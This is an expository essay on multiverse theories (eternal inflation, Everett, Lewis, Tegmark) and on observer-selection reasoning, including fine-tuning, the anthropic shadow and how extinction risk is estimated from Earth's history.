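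Physicists explained the stability of the proton in the same way, by a law that conserves the number of heavy particles such as protons and neutrons. Grand unified theories drop that law. According to the *Ad Astra White Paper* (2026), the simplest of them predicted a proton lifetime near 10³⁰ years, which experiments excluded in the 1980s. In *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020), Takenaka, Abe and colleagues analysed 22 years of data from Super-Kamiokande, a huge tank of water under a Japanese mountain. This was equivalent to watching about 1.5 × 10³⁵ protons for a year. If the lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion were 10³³ years, about 150 protons would have decayed that way. They found no such decays, and put the lifetime above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years at 90 percent confidence. Physicists still use this limit, for example in *Exploring the Supersymmetric Grand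 Unified Theories with Gauge Mediation* (2026). A larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, should start in 2028 and be sensitive to lifetimes up to about 10³⁵ years. If it also finds no decays, a law may forbid them, or the lifetime may be even longer.

### Eternal inflation

Guth, who proposed inflation, thinks that in nearly all versions of the theory, inflation always continues somewhere. The energy of an unstable state called a "false vacuum" drives the expansion. Where a patch of false vacuum decays, a local big bang starts what Guth calls a pocket universe. The rest expands faster than it decays. In his simplified example, an inflating region triples in size while a third of it decays, which leaves two inflating regions as large as the first. After ten steps there are 1,024 inflating regions and 1,023 pocket universes.

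These universes could all have the same physics, but they might differ if string theory, an unconfirmed theory that unites gravity with quantum mechanics, is correct. String theory seems to allow an enormous number of vacuum states, perhaps 10¹⁰⁰⁰ by Guth's figure, each with its own particle masses and constants of nature. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, explains how a bubble of one state can form inside another by quantum tunnelling, in which a system crosses a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb.

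"Possible" here means that the underlying physics gives an outcome a non-zero chance. This covers far less than everything conceivable, and Janssen stresses that the theory does not allow just anything. Nobody knows how many vacua there are. *Conceptual challenges on the road to the multiverse* (Alonso-Serrano and Jannes, 2019) describes an argument that most of the apparent solutions are inconsistent, possibly leaving only one. Guth notes that inflation might populate only a small minority of the vacua that do exist.

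The evidence for other pocket universes is indirect. Inflation explains why the universe is so uniform and so nearly flat, and its simplest models fit the cosmic background radiation well. Someone can therefore accept other pocket universes as a consequence of a theory that has had some success with things we can observe, without assuming that possibilities ought to be real. The claim that these universes differ from one another depends on string theory and has much weaker support.

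### Everett's many worlds

In quantum mechanics the state of a system changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation. Textbooks add that a measurement makes the state collapse to a single outcome. In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed dropping the collapse. The state of the universe after a measurement is then a sum of terms:

|Ψ⟩ = Σ αᵢ |world i⟩

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002) writes the quantum state of the universe as a sum and treats each term as a world in which ordinary objects have definite states. The term's coefficient, αᵢ, is the world's amplitude, and |αᵢ|² is its weight, or "measure of existence".

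An outcome is possible in Everett's theory only if its amplitude is not zero. Suppose that a photon can reach a certain spot by two routes, with amplitudes of 1/2 and −1/2. These cancel, so the photon does not land there in any world, although it could if one route were blocked. The theory therefore realizes every outcome that quantum mechanics allows from the actual starting state, but not every universe that someone can describe without contradiction.

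The weights also matter. If a measurement gives A with weight 0.9 and B with weight 0.1, and it is repeated ten times, all 1,024 sequences of results occur, including ten Bs in a row. Only 56 sequences contain eight or more As, but together they have 93 percent of the weight. If we counted each sequence equally, we would expect about as many Bs as As, and experiments would have refuted the theory long ago.

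The main argument for Everett's theory is that it needs only one law of change and no extra rule for measurements. Experiments can't favour it over the standard view because, as Janssen says, the two make identical predictions. The main difficulty is explaining why the weights should guide anyone's expectations if every outcome is certain to occur. The encyclopedia article describes an "illusion of probability", which leaves open why it is rational to act on the illusion.

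### Lewis's possible worlds

David Lewis believed in many more worlds than Everett did. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986) he argued that every way a world could be is a way that some world is. These worlds are as concrete as ours, but they have no connection to it in space, time or causation, and nothing generates them. He thought philosophers should accept them because they are useful, which is much the same reason that mathematicians accept sets. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis (1941–2001)*, he did not want to leave "possibly" and "necessarily" unanalysed. With enough worlds, he could define something as possible if it is true in at least one world and necessary if it is true in all of them.

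But this definition makes his statement of plenitude trivial, because if a way a world could be just is a world, the statement means only that every world is a world. *modal plenitude and rationalism* (2006), a blog post, quotes Lewis's admission that this would hold even if there were only seventeen worlds, or none. He therefore needed a principle to specify which worlds exist without using the word "possible" in the same way, and he chose recombination. In the version Schwarz gives in *A better Principle of Recombination?*, for any parts of any worlds and any number of duplicates of them, some world contains those duplicates and nothing else, provided that they fit into a possible space-time. For example, duplicates of a horse from one world and a horn from another can form a unicorn in a third.

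Schwarz reports a problem that Daniel Nolan raised with the words "and nothing else". If B consists of two duplicates of A, no world can contain one B, one A and nothing else. But much of the principle's purpose was to rule out that one thing must always accompany another, and without those words it no longer does so.

Recombination generates many worlds, but it generates all possible worlds only if the stock of parts is already complete. Recombining the parts of a world with three stones gives worlds with one stone, a thousand stones or only chips of stone, but none with a horse. Wilson (2021), in *Plenitude and Recombination*, observes that Lewis never said exactly what plenitude is. Bricker (2014), in *Plenitude of Structures*, defends a separate principle for the structures that worlds can have, using mathematics as a guide.

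The proviso about space-time prevents a contradiction that Peter Forrest and David Armstrong pointed out in 1984. If recombination had no limits, one big world could contain a separate duplicate of every world. Let K be the number of electrons in this big world. For every selection of one or more of these electrons, there is another world that keeps just those and deletes the rest. There are 2ᴷ − 1 such worlds, and the big world has to contain a separate duplicate of each. Every duplicate has at least one electron, so the big world has at least 2ᴷ − 1 electrons. But 2ᴷ − 1 is greater than K for any K above one, including infinite K, which contradicts the assumption that the big world has exactly K electrons.

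Lewis replied that the big world need not exist, because there may be no possible space-time large enough to hold all the others. This removes the contradiction but commits him to a limit on the size of space-times, and recombination doesn't determine that limit. *Postscript to Principles* (2016) makes clear that Lewis did not want recombination by itself to settle which space-times are possible. Leaving that question to another part of the theory is reasonable, but an unexplained maximum size fits poorly in a theory that is supposed to include every way a world could be.

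### Nozick and Tegmark

In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick came to his principle of fecundity by asking why there is something rather than nothing. He pointed out that the question treats nothingness as the natural state and anything else as a departure that needs a reason. If no possibility has this special status, we might suppose that all of them are realized, in realms that do not interact, one of which is empty. "Possible" has to apply to single realms and not to reality as a whole, because "there is only one realm" is a possible description of reality that contradicts fecundity.

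Nozick also suggested that fecundity might explain itself. If it is one of the possibilities, and all possibilities are realized, then it is realized too. He granted that this is no proof. The sentence "Every sentence of exactly eight words is true" also applies to itself, but it is false. His argument from equal treatment has a further gap. If there is no reason to prefer one possibility to another, we can treat them equally by giving each the same probability and still suppose that only one is real, as in a fair lottery with one winner.

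The physicist Max Tegmark divides multiverses into four levels, which Alonso-Serrano and Jannes summarize. The first contains distant regions with the same laws and constants as ours, the second contains regions with different constants, and the third contains Everett's branches. At the fourth level, every mathematical structure is a physically real universe, so "possible" means mathematically consistent, and nothing has to generate the worlds. Tegmark argues that a reality independent of human beings must have a complete description free of human concepts, that only mathematics can provide one, and that anything with such a description is a mathematical structure. If one structure is physically real, he sees no reason why the others should not be.

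The weak step in Tegmark's argument is the move from saying that the universe has a mathematical description to saying that it is a mathematical structure. An equation can perfectly describe the waves in a bathtub without being water. Tegmark has also considered limiting the ensemble to structures that a computer could calculate, which shows how much the theory depends on what counts as possible.

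### Why infinity is not enough

Lewis, Nozick and Tegmark assume a complete collection of worlds. In eternal inflation, completeness has to follow from the physics. An infinite number of universes does not guarantee it, just as the infinite set of even numbers contains no odd numbers.

Joshua Knobe, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin (2006) concluded from recent cosmology that every history with a non-zero probability happens in infinitely many regions. For that, the regions have to be something like independent trials. If a single event in the early universe fixed the strength of gravity for all of them, adding regions would not produce a second value. The chances must also not shrink too fast. Suppose that an event has a chance of 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. The chance that it has not happened after N trials is

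(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/(N + 1)) = 1/(N + 1)

which falls to zero, so the event is practically certain to happen in the end. If the chance instead starts at 1/4 and halves each time, the event will probably never happen. In general, if the trials are independent and the chances add up to infinity, the event happens infinitely often with probability one. If their sum is finite, it happens at most finitely many times.

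Even if the chances are the same in every region, infinitely many regions do not realize every possibility. If someone in each region, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, tosses a coin forever, there is a possible sequence that differs from the first region's in the first toss, from the second region's in the second toss, and so on. That sequence occurs in no region. With fair and independent coins, every finite run of tosses will turn up somewhere, but most endless sequences never will. Knobe and his co-authors avoid this problem because their conclusion covers only outcomes with nonzero probability, and any particular endless sequence has probability zero. That conclusion implies that we have distant duplicates, but it is weaker than the principle of plenitude.

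### The measure problem

If everything with a non-zero chance happens infinitely often, we can't tell whether to expect something here just from knowing that it happens somewhere. We would need to know what fraction of universes contain it, but the number that contain it and the total number are both infinite.

Guth illustrates the difficulty with whole numbers. In the usual order, 1, 2, 3, 4, half of them are odd. But we can also list them as

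1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but if we stop after N entries and let N grow, the fraction of odd numbers approaches 2/3. With numbers we can at least say that the usual order is the natural one. Pocket universes have no such order, because observers who move differently disagree about which of two universes formed first.

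A measure determines such fractions by assigning a weight to each part of an ensemble. One apparently natural measure is to choose a time coordinate and count everything that exists at a given moment. Guth shows that a simple version of this has an absurd result. The number of pocket universes grows by a factor of about e^(10³⁷) every second, so at any moment nearly all of them have only just formed. Universes old enough for a civilization like ours vastly outnumber those that are one second older. This measure therefore implies that almost certainly no civilization in the visible universe is even one second ahead of us. Guth remarks that this might explain why SETI has found nothing, but he thinks it more plausible that the measure is wrong.

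In *Is there any coherent measure for eternal inflation?*, Olum (2012) proposed general axioms for a measure and proved that no measure satisfies them in one simple model of an infinite universe. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) notes that most approaches nevertheless lead to similar conclusions, though it agrees, as does Janssen, that the problem is not fully solved. Everett's theory has an advantage here because its weights come from the quantum state, whereas Lewis, Nozick and Tegmark provide worlds without saying how much weight each should have.

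### Are so many worlds extravagant?

Occam's razor is the principle that we should not assume more than we need. Kragh quotes the philosopher Alan Baker's remark that the razor forbids us to postulate unicorns whereas plenitude requires us to. In *Multiverse Scenarios in Cosmology*, Vaas (2010) defends multiverses as legitimate science but grants that, for simplicity and testability, we should explain as much as we can with one universe.

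Lewis answered that the number of kinds of thing a theory posits matters more than the number of things. We already believe in one concrete world, and he only asks us to believe in more things of that kind. Tegmark gives a stronger answer, that an ensemble can be simpler than one of its members. The phrase "all strings of a million binary digits" is a short description of a set, but a typical string in the set has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short descriptions than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits. If simplicity means a short description, a single universe with many arbitrary details may be less simple than the set of all universes.

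This is right about descriptions, but a theory also has to predict what we observe. *A Theological Argument for an Everett Multiverse* (Page 2012) multiplies a theory's prior probability, which is higher for simpler theories, by the probability that the theory gives to our observations. The theory that all possible observations exist with equal probability is so simple that Page might give it a prior of 1/4, but if there are infinitely many possible observations, it gives ours a probability of zero.

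The same trade-off arises in the finite case of the strings. A theory that specifies one particular string needs about a million digits, so its prior is about 2^(−1,000,000), but it predicts that string with certainty. The theory that all the strings exist has a prior close to one, but if the strings count equally, it gives us only a 2^(−1,000,000) chance of observing that one. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observation gives about the same result for both theories, so the second theory's shorter description gives it no advantage.

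An ensemble theory is preferable only if it is simpler than its rivals and its measure makes observations like ours reasonably likely. Page prefers Everett's theory for its elegance, and argues that God would too. The theory drops the collapse rule and, if its branch weights can serve as probabilities, predicts our observations just as well. Tegmark's fourth level may have the shortest description of all, but nobody can calculate how likely it makes our observations until someone gives it a measure.

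## Observer selection and the estimation of extinction risk

An observation selection effect is a bias in evidence that arises because observers can exist only under some conditions. An anthropic explanation combines such an effect with an ensemble, so that a surprising feature of our surroundings needs no special cause if it occurs somewhere in the ensemble and observers can live only where it does. Some philosophers and astronomers apply similar reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. We could not find an event in the Earth's past that would have prevented us from existing, so they suspect that the record of that past makes the Earth look safer than it is.

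### Fontenelle's comets

By 1686 astronomers knew that many comets travel on long, steeply tilted orbits, whereas the planets all orbit the Sun in nearly the same plane. Fontenelle thought the reason was "extremely evident". If comets moved in the same plane as the planets, he argued, they would often strike the Earth or sweep it with their tails, and its inhabitants could not survive this for long.

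Ćirković reads the passage as an anthropic explanation. Comet orbits vary from one planetary system to another, and intelligent life arises only in systems where collisions are rare. Any observer will therefore see comets on harmless orbits, however unusual such orbits may be. Newton, by contrast, thought the planets moved in such good order because someone had chosen to arrange them that way.

The passage mentions only our system, and a reader could as easily take it to mean that God arranged the comets for our safety. Ćirković adds the ensemble, drawing on Fontenelle's general picture of the universe.

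Astronomers can now explain the tilt of comets' orbits. Many comets come from a roughly spherical cloud around the solar system, so they arrive from all directions. If other systems have similar clouds, tilted orbits are normal and observer selection isn't needed to explain them. The selection argument may apply better to the rate of impacts. According to the "rare Earth" hypothesis of Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee, complex life is rare partly because impacts usually prevent it. Ćirković points out that other systems should then have higher impact rates than ours on average, which astronomers could in principle check.

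Fontenelle's explanation needs many real systems that differ in how often collisions occur, but not every possible system. If ours were the only one, we could still infer from being alive that collisions had been rare, but our survival would not explain why they were rare.

### Fine-tuned constants

Life seems to depend on several constants of nature falling within narrow ranges. If the energy of empty space were much larger, for example, the universe would have expanded too fast for galaxies to form. Physicists call this apparent dependence fine-tuning. The anthropic explanation is the same as for comets. The constants vary between universes, and only universes with suitable constants contain anyone to measure them.

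Alonso-Serrano and Jannes observe that explaining the physical constants by a multiverse replaces one question with another, how likely our constants' values are among its universes. If we are typical observers, the constants should not be much more favourable to life than life requires. That would be a real test, but physicists have not agreed on the probability measure needed to apply it. Astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars since Fontenelle's day, but nobody has observed another universe.

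An ensemble can help explain a feature only if that feature varies across it. Baxter (2026) argues in *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* that if life is extremely rare, its existence supports theories on which many histories are real. Everett's branches could help explain life if the rare step was a chemical accident at its origin, because that accident could happen in some branches and not in others. They would not help if the rare thing was a set of physical constants suitable for life, since branches ordinarily share the same constants. Baxter adds that a deeper theory might let the constants vary between branches.

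### The inverse gambler's fallacy

In 1987 the philosopher Ian Hacking objected to inferring many universes from ours. He imagined a gambler who sees one roll of two dice come up double six and concludes that there must have been many rolls already that evening. This is the inverse gambler's fallacy, because the chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36 whether it is the first roll or the hundredth.

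The gambler would be right if he had heard only that a double six had come up at some time during the evening. The chance of that is about 3 percent with one roll and 94 percent with a hundred. But he has evidence about a particular roll, and he may not replace it with that less specific fact. Hacking applied this objection to universes that exist one after another. In 2000 Roger White extended it to every kind of multiverse, arguing that other universes do not make this one more likely to permit life. Friederich also calls this the "this universe objection".

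*Finetuning, many worlds, and the 'inverse gambler's fallacy'* (2005) accepts that Hacking found a real fallacy but denies that arguments for many universes commit it. Bradley (2009) argues in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects* that the inference depends on how the universe with life came to be the one we observe. Suppose that the gambler is asleep, and a friend wakes him at the first double six. If he is awake, that is good evidence of many rolls, because a single roll would probably have left him asleep. We resemble the sleeper, since no one can observe a universe without life.

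White would answer that the extra universes must make it more likely that *I* observe something, not merely that someone does. The best reply is in Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell's *Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (2021). In their simplified case, there is either one universe, labelled One on the outside, or two, labelled One and Two. Say that each has a one in ten chance of containing life. White is right that Universe One has this chance either way. But people inside a universe cannot see its label, so they don't know that "my universe" is Universe One and can't simply give "my universe contains life" the same one in ten chance. The chance that anyone exists to ask the question is 10 percent with one universe and 19 percent with two.

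Isaacs and colleagues show that the three leading rules for reasoning about one's own place in the world all count fine-tuned life as evidence for a multiverse, and they prove two theorems that extend the result to other reasonable rules. This seems to answer the charge that the inference is a fallacy. It gives less support to the argument from fine-tuning in particular, because on one of the three rules, fine-tuning adds no evidence beyond the fact that we are alive.

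Much more ordinary evidence can have the same effect. Isaacs and colleagues imagine someone who gives odds of a million to one against there being 10¹⁰⁰ universes instead of one, and who then learns only that somebody, somewhere, has read a certain 410-page book of random letters. Somebody is nearly 10¹⁰⁰ times more likely to have read that exact book if there are 10¹⁰⁰ universes, so the person should become almost certain of the multiverse. If a book of random letters is such strong evidence, physicists hardly needed to discover fine-tuning to support the multiverse.

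### The anthropic shadow

Selection could also hide dangers. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, consider a catastrophe, such as a huge volcanic eruption, that had probability P of happening in some past period. If it happened, observers would still exist today with probability Q. If it did not, they would certainly exist. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is

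PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Let the chance of the eruption, P, be 0.5 and the chance that it leaves observers, Q, be 0.1, and imagine 1,000 planets. The eruption happens on 500 planets and leaves observers on 50 of them, while the other 500 all have observers. Of the 550 planets with observers, 50 have the eruption in their past, a rate of about 0.09. The true chance is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as Q falls toward zero, and the three conclude that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly have killed everyone. The planets need not exist, because the formula uses only probabilities.

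Ćirković and colleagues expect observer selection bias to affect estimates of hazards that scientists study mainly through traces on the Earth, such as impacts and supervolcanoes. The supervolcanic eruption at Toba in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago may have reduced humanity to around a thousand people. The bias hardly affects estimates of the danger from a passing black hole, because these rest on what astronomers know about the stars around us. Estimates of impact risk also now depend more on telescope surveys than on craters. Ćirković and colleagues suggest that the lack of very large, young craters may illustrate the bias, but such impacts are so rare that a short recent period would probably contain none anyway.

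The most extreme case Ćirković and colleagues consider is vacuum decay, in which a bubble of a more stable vacuum spreads at the speed of light and destroys whatever it reaches. In 1983 Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators could not plausibly trigger it, since cosmic rays had struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies for 4.5 billion years without doing so. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this record should not reassure us, because the probability of surviving vacuum decay, Q, is zero, so nobody could have observed any other outcome.

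### Dating the Earth

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already looked for evidence free of this bias. For most cosmic disasters, they found it in objects whose destruction would not have harmed us. For instance, no planet from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed into a black hole in the past 4.6 billion years. This test does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble of decayed vacuum would reach us at the same moment as the light that would reveal it.

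For vacuum decay they used the Earth's date of formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Suppose that such catastrophes strike a region once every τ years on average, so that it escapes for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). Let f(t) describe when habitable planets would form if there were no catastrophes. Among planets with observers, the formation dates then follow

f(t) e^(−t/τ)

up to a constant. The time that observers take to evolve drops out, because it affects early and late planets alike. If τ is small, nearly all observers live on planets that formed early, and the Earth's late date would be a strange accident. With τ at 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would find a planet as late as ours. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that these catastrophes happen no more than about once in a billion years. They took f(t)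 from simulations of habitable planets in the Milky Way, but the argument itself needs only a probability for each formation date.

Kent (2005), in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, pointed out that the extra factor assumes that a catastrophe can stop a planet from forming as well as destroy it afterwards. If disasters strike only existing planets, as asteroids do, a late planet has the same chance as an early one of surviving its first few billion years, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate of disasters. Vacuum decay, however, would also prevent later planets from forming. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

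Tegmark and Bostrom also put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year, assuming that nature produces the same dangerous events at least a thousand times as often. Kent replied that on the most cautious assumptions the factor was only ten. He also doubted that 10⁻¹² was reassuring. With six billion people alive, it comes to 0.006 expected deaths a year, but that figure leaves out every future generation.

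### Is survival evidence of safety?

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that there was never a bias to avoid. The figure of 5.5 describes how seldom survivors would find eruptions in their past if the chance of an eruption were 0.5. People who estimate risks reason in the opposite direction, from how often eruptions happened to the chance of one.

Suppose that each of n periods has a chance p of an eruption, and that life survives each eruption with probability q. The probability of exactly k eruptions, none of them fatal, is

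[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ qᵏ

The last factor, qᵏ, does not depend on p, so it does not affect which value of p makes the record most probable. That value is k/n, the observed frequency, just as it would be for coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues give the same formula, in different notation, when they extend their model to several disasters, but they do not draw this conclusion.

The mistake is to leave out the evidence that survival provides. Suppose a record of eleven periods contains one eruption, and q is again 0.1. Among survivors, such a record is typical if p is 0.5, and given survival it favours that value over 1/11 by about 4 to 1. But the probability that life survives eleven periods is about 39 percent if p is 1/11 and only 0.14 percent if p is 0.5, so survival favours the lower value by about 280 to 1. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower value by about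 70 to 1.

A common analogy for the anthropic shadow is a fishing net with six-inch holes, which would catch only big fish even if the pond were full of small ones. Thomas replies that the size of the holes normally doesn't depend on the fish. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, large holes would be good evidence that there were no small ones. Our survival is like the size of the holes in this second net, because it depends on the rate of catastrophes. Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and would have existed whatever happened here. She can clearly use the Earth's long survival as evidence, and we know everything relevant that she knows.

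On this view, Tegmark and Bostrom's indirect method was unnecessary. Counting the 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay gives an average interval of at least 4.5 billion years at the 95 percent level, whereas their method gives 2.5 billion. Thomas makes the same point about a 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. If the risk were 7 in 100,000 a year, our species would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting its roughly 200,000 years. Allowing for the time observers need to evolve does not weaken this evidence.

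Two earlier forum posts, *Against Anthropic Shadow* and *Anthropically Blind*, defended ordinary methods against the anthropic shadow. A commenter on the second replied that a shadow appears when disaster requires several coins to come up 1 together. But if the survivors have seen every toss, the probability of the whole record is still the product of the probabilities for the separate coins, and the fact that they survived adds no further evidence.

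Defenders of the anthropic shadow have a better reply if there are a great many planets, since some will have observers even if catastrophes are frequent. Suppose each of us should reason as if picked at random from the observers who actually exist. All of them live on planets that lasted long enough for observers to evolve, however frequent catastrophes are, so our planet's survival is no evidence about the rate, and the factor of 5.5 returns. On a rival rule, our existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers. Fewer catastrophes mean more planets with observers, so our survival again counts fully as evidence that catastrophes are rare. Thomas uses neither rule and holds that we should match our expectations to the known chances for our own planet.

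*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) calls the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. Before we treat ourselves as typical, we have to say which population we are typical of, and philosophers have not settled this question. Still, Thomas seems right that the original argument, which used only probabilities, produces no anthropic shadow once survival counts as evidence. The effect returns only if a large ensemble really exists and we adopt a disputed rule for reasoning about it. Even someone who accepts that rule can use Tegmark and Bostrom's bound, because it does not rely on our survival as evidence.

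Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the anthropic shadow and estimates that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which would still leave millions of years. He worries more that some natural catastrophe is overdue and that a small human action could trigger it. Without the shadow, there is much less reason to think that one is overdue. None of these calculations covers dangers that people have only recently created, such as nuclear war or engineered diseases, because those dangers were absent from the Earth's past.

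### Would extinction matter less?

If other worlds survive, someone might conclude that the end of this one is no great loss. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Adams raised a similar worry about Lewis's possible worlds, asking what is wrong with bringing about an evil if it will occur in some other world anyway. Lewis replied that nobody can change the total of good and evil across all worlds, so his theory is a problem only for people whose sole aim is to improve that total. Most of us care about the people around us and about what we ourselves do to them, and we refrain from murder for those reasons rather than to reduce the number of murders in all of reality.

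This answer is good insofar as extinction means the deaths of everyone now alive, since survivors elsewhere don't help them. It is less complete for people who want to prevent extinction so that music, science or conscious life will still exist somewhere, because a large enough ensemble will contain these anyway. But people who want humanity's own history to continue lose as much from extinction as they would if there were only one world.

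Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin considered what follows for ethics if every history with a non-zero chance happens in infinitely many regions. Bostrom (2002), in *Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds*, notes that even standard Big Bang cosmology implies infinitely many planets if space is flat or open and has the simplest shape. In such a universe the sum of happiness may be infinite, in which case the loss of one civilization would not reduce it. But no ordinary crime would reduce it either, so this counts more against judging actions by an infinite sum than in favor of indifference to extinction.

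Knobe and his co-authors also applied their cosmology to the doomsday argument. *The Quantum Doomsday Argument* explains that, on this argument, the number of people born before us is evidence about how many people will ever live. Suppose that about 100 billion people came before us. If 200 billion people will ever live, a person picked at random has a one in 200 billion chance of having our exact place in the order of births. If 200 trillion will live, the chance is a thousand times smaller. Our place therefore seems to favour early extinction by a thousand to one.

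If there are infinitely many civilizations, the doomsday argument no longer works for ours in particular. Every civilization that gets as far as ours has exactly one person at each place in the birth order up to now, whether it ends next year or lasts a million years. A person's place therefore gives no evidence about how long their civilization will last. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin conclude that the argument applies only to things that would change the average lifetime of all civilizations. It might count against a law of nature that lets most civilizations last a very long time, but it does not make a nuclear war here any more likely. This answer requires the other civilizations to actually exist, because otherwise there is nothing to compare ours with.

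Everett's theory might seem to offer more comfort, since people will survive a danger in some branch if survival has any amplitude at all. But the branches carry weights. If a quantum event has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, people survive in branches with 99 percent of the weight. If the chance is 99 percent, they still survive, but in branches with 1 percent of the weight. Someone who asks only whether anybody survives has no reason to prefer the first case to the second, or to wear a seat belt. If we instead multiply the value of each outcome by its weight and add up the results, we get

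Σ |αᵢ|² vᵢ

where vᵢ is the value of what happens in branch i. This is the ordinary expected value, so reducing a risk from 99 percent to 1 percent is worth as much as it would be in a single world.

The main difficulty for Everett's theory is still explaining why the weights should guide anyone, but a person who ignores them gives up the theory's agreement with experiment. Baxter acknowledges a similar objection to his own argument, that the mere existence of low-weight branches with life may not explain why we are in one.

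Many dangers are also uncertain only because we don't know some fact that is the same in nearly every branch. If an asteroid is already on course to hit the Earth next year, it will hit in almost every branch. If astronomers put the risk at 50 percent because their data are poor, that doesn't mean people will survive in half the branches.
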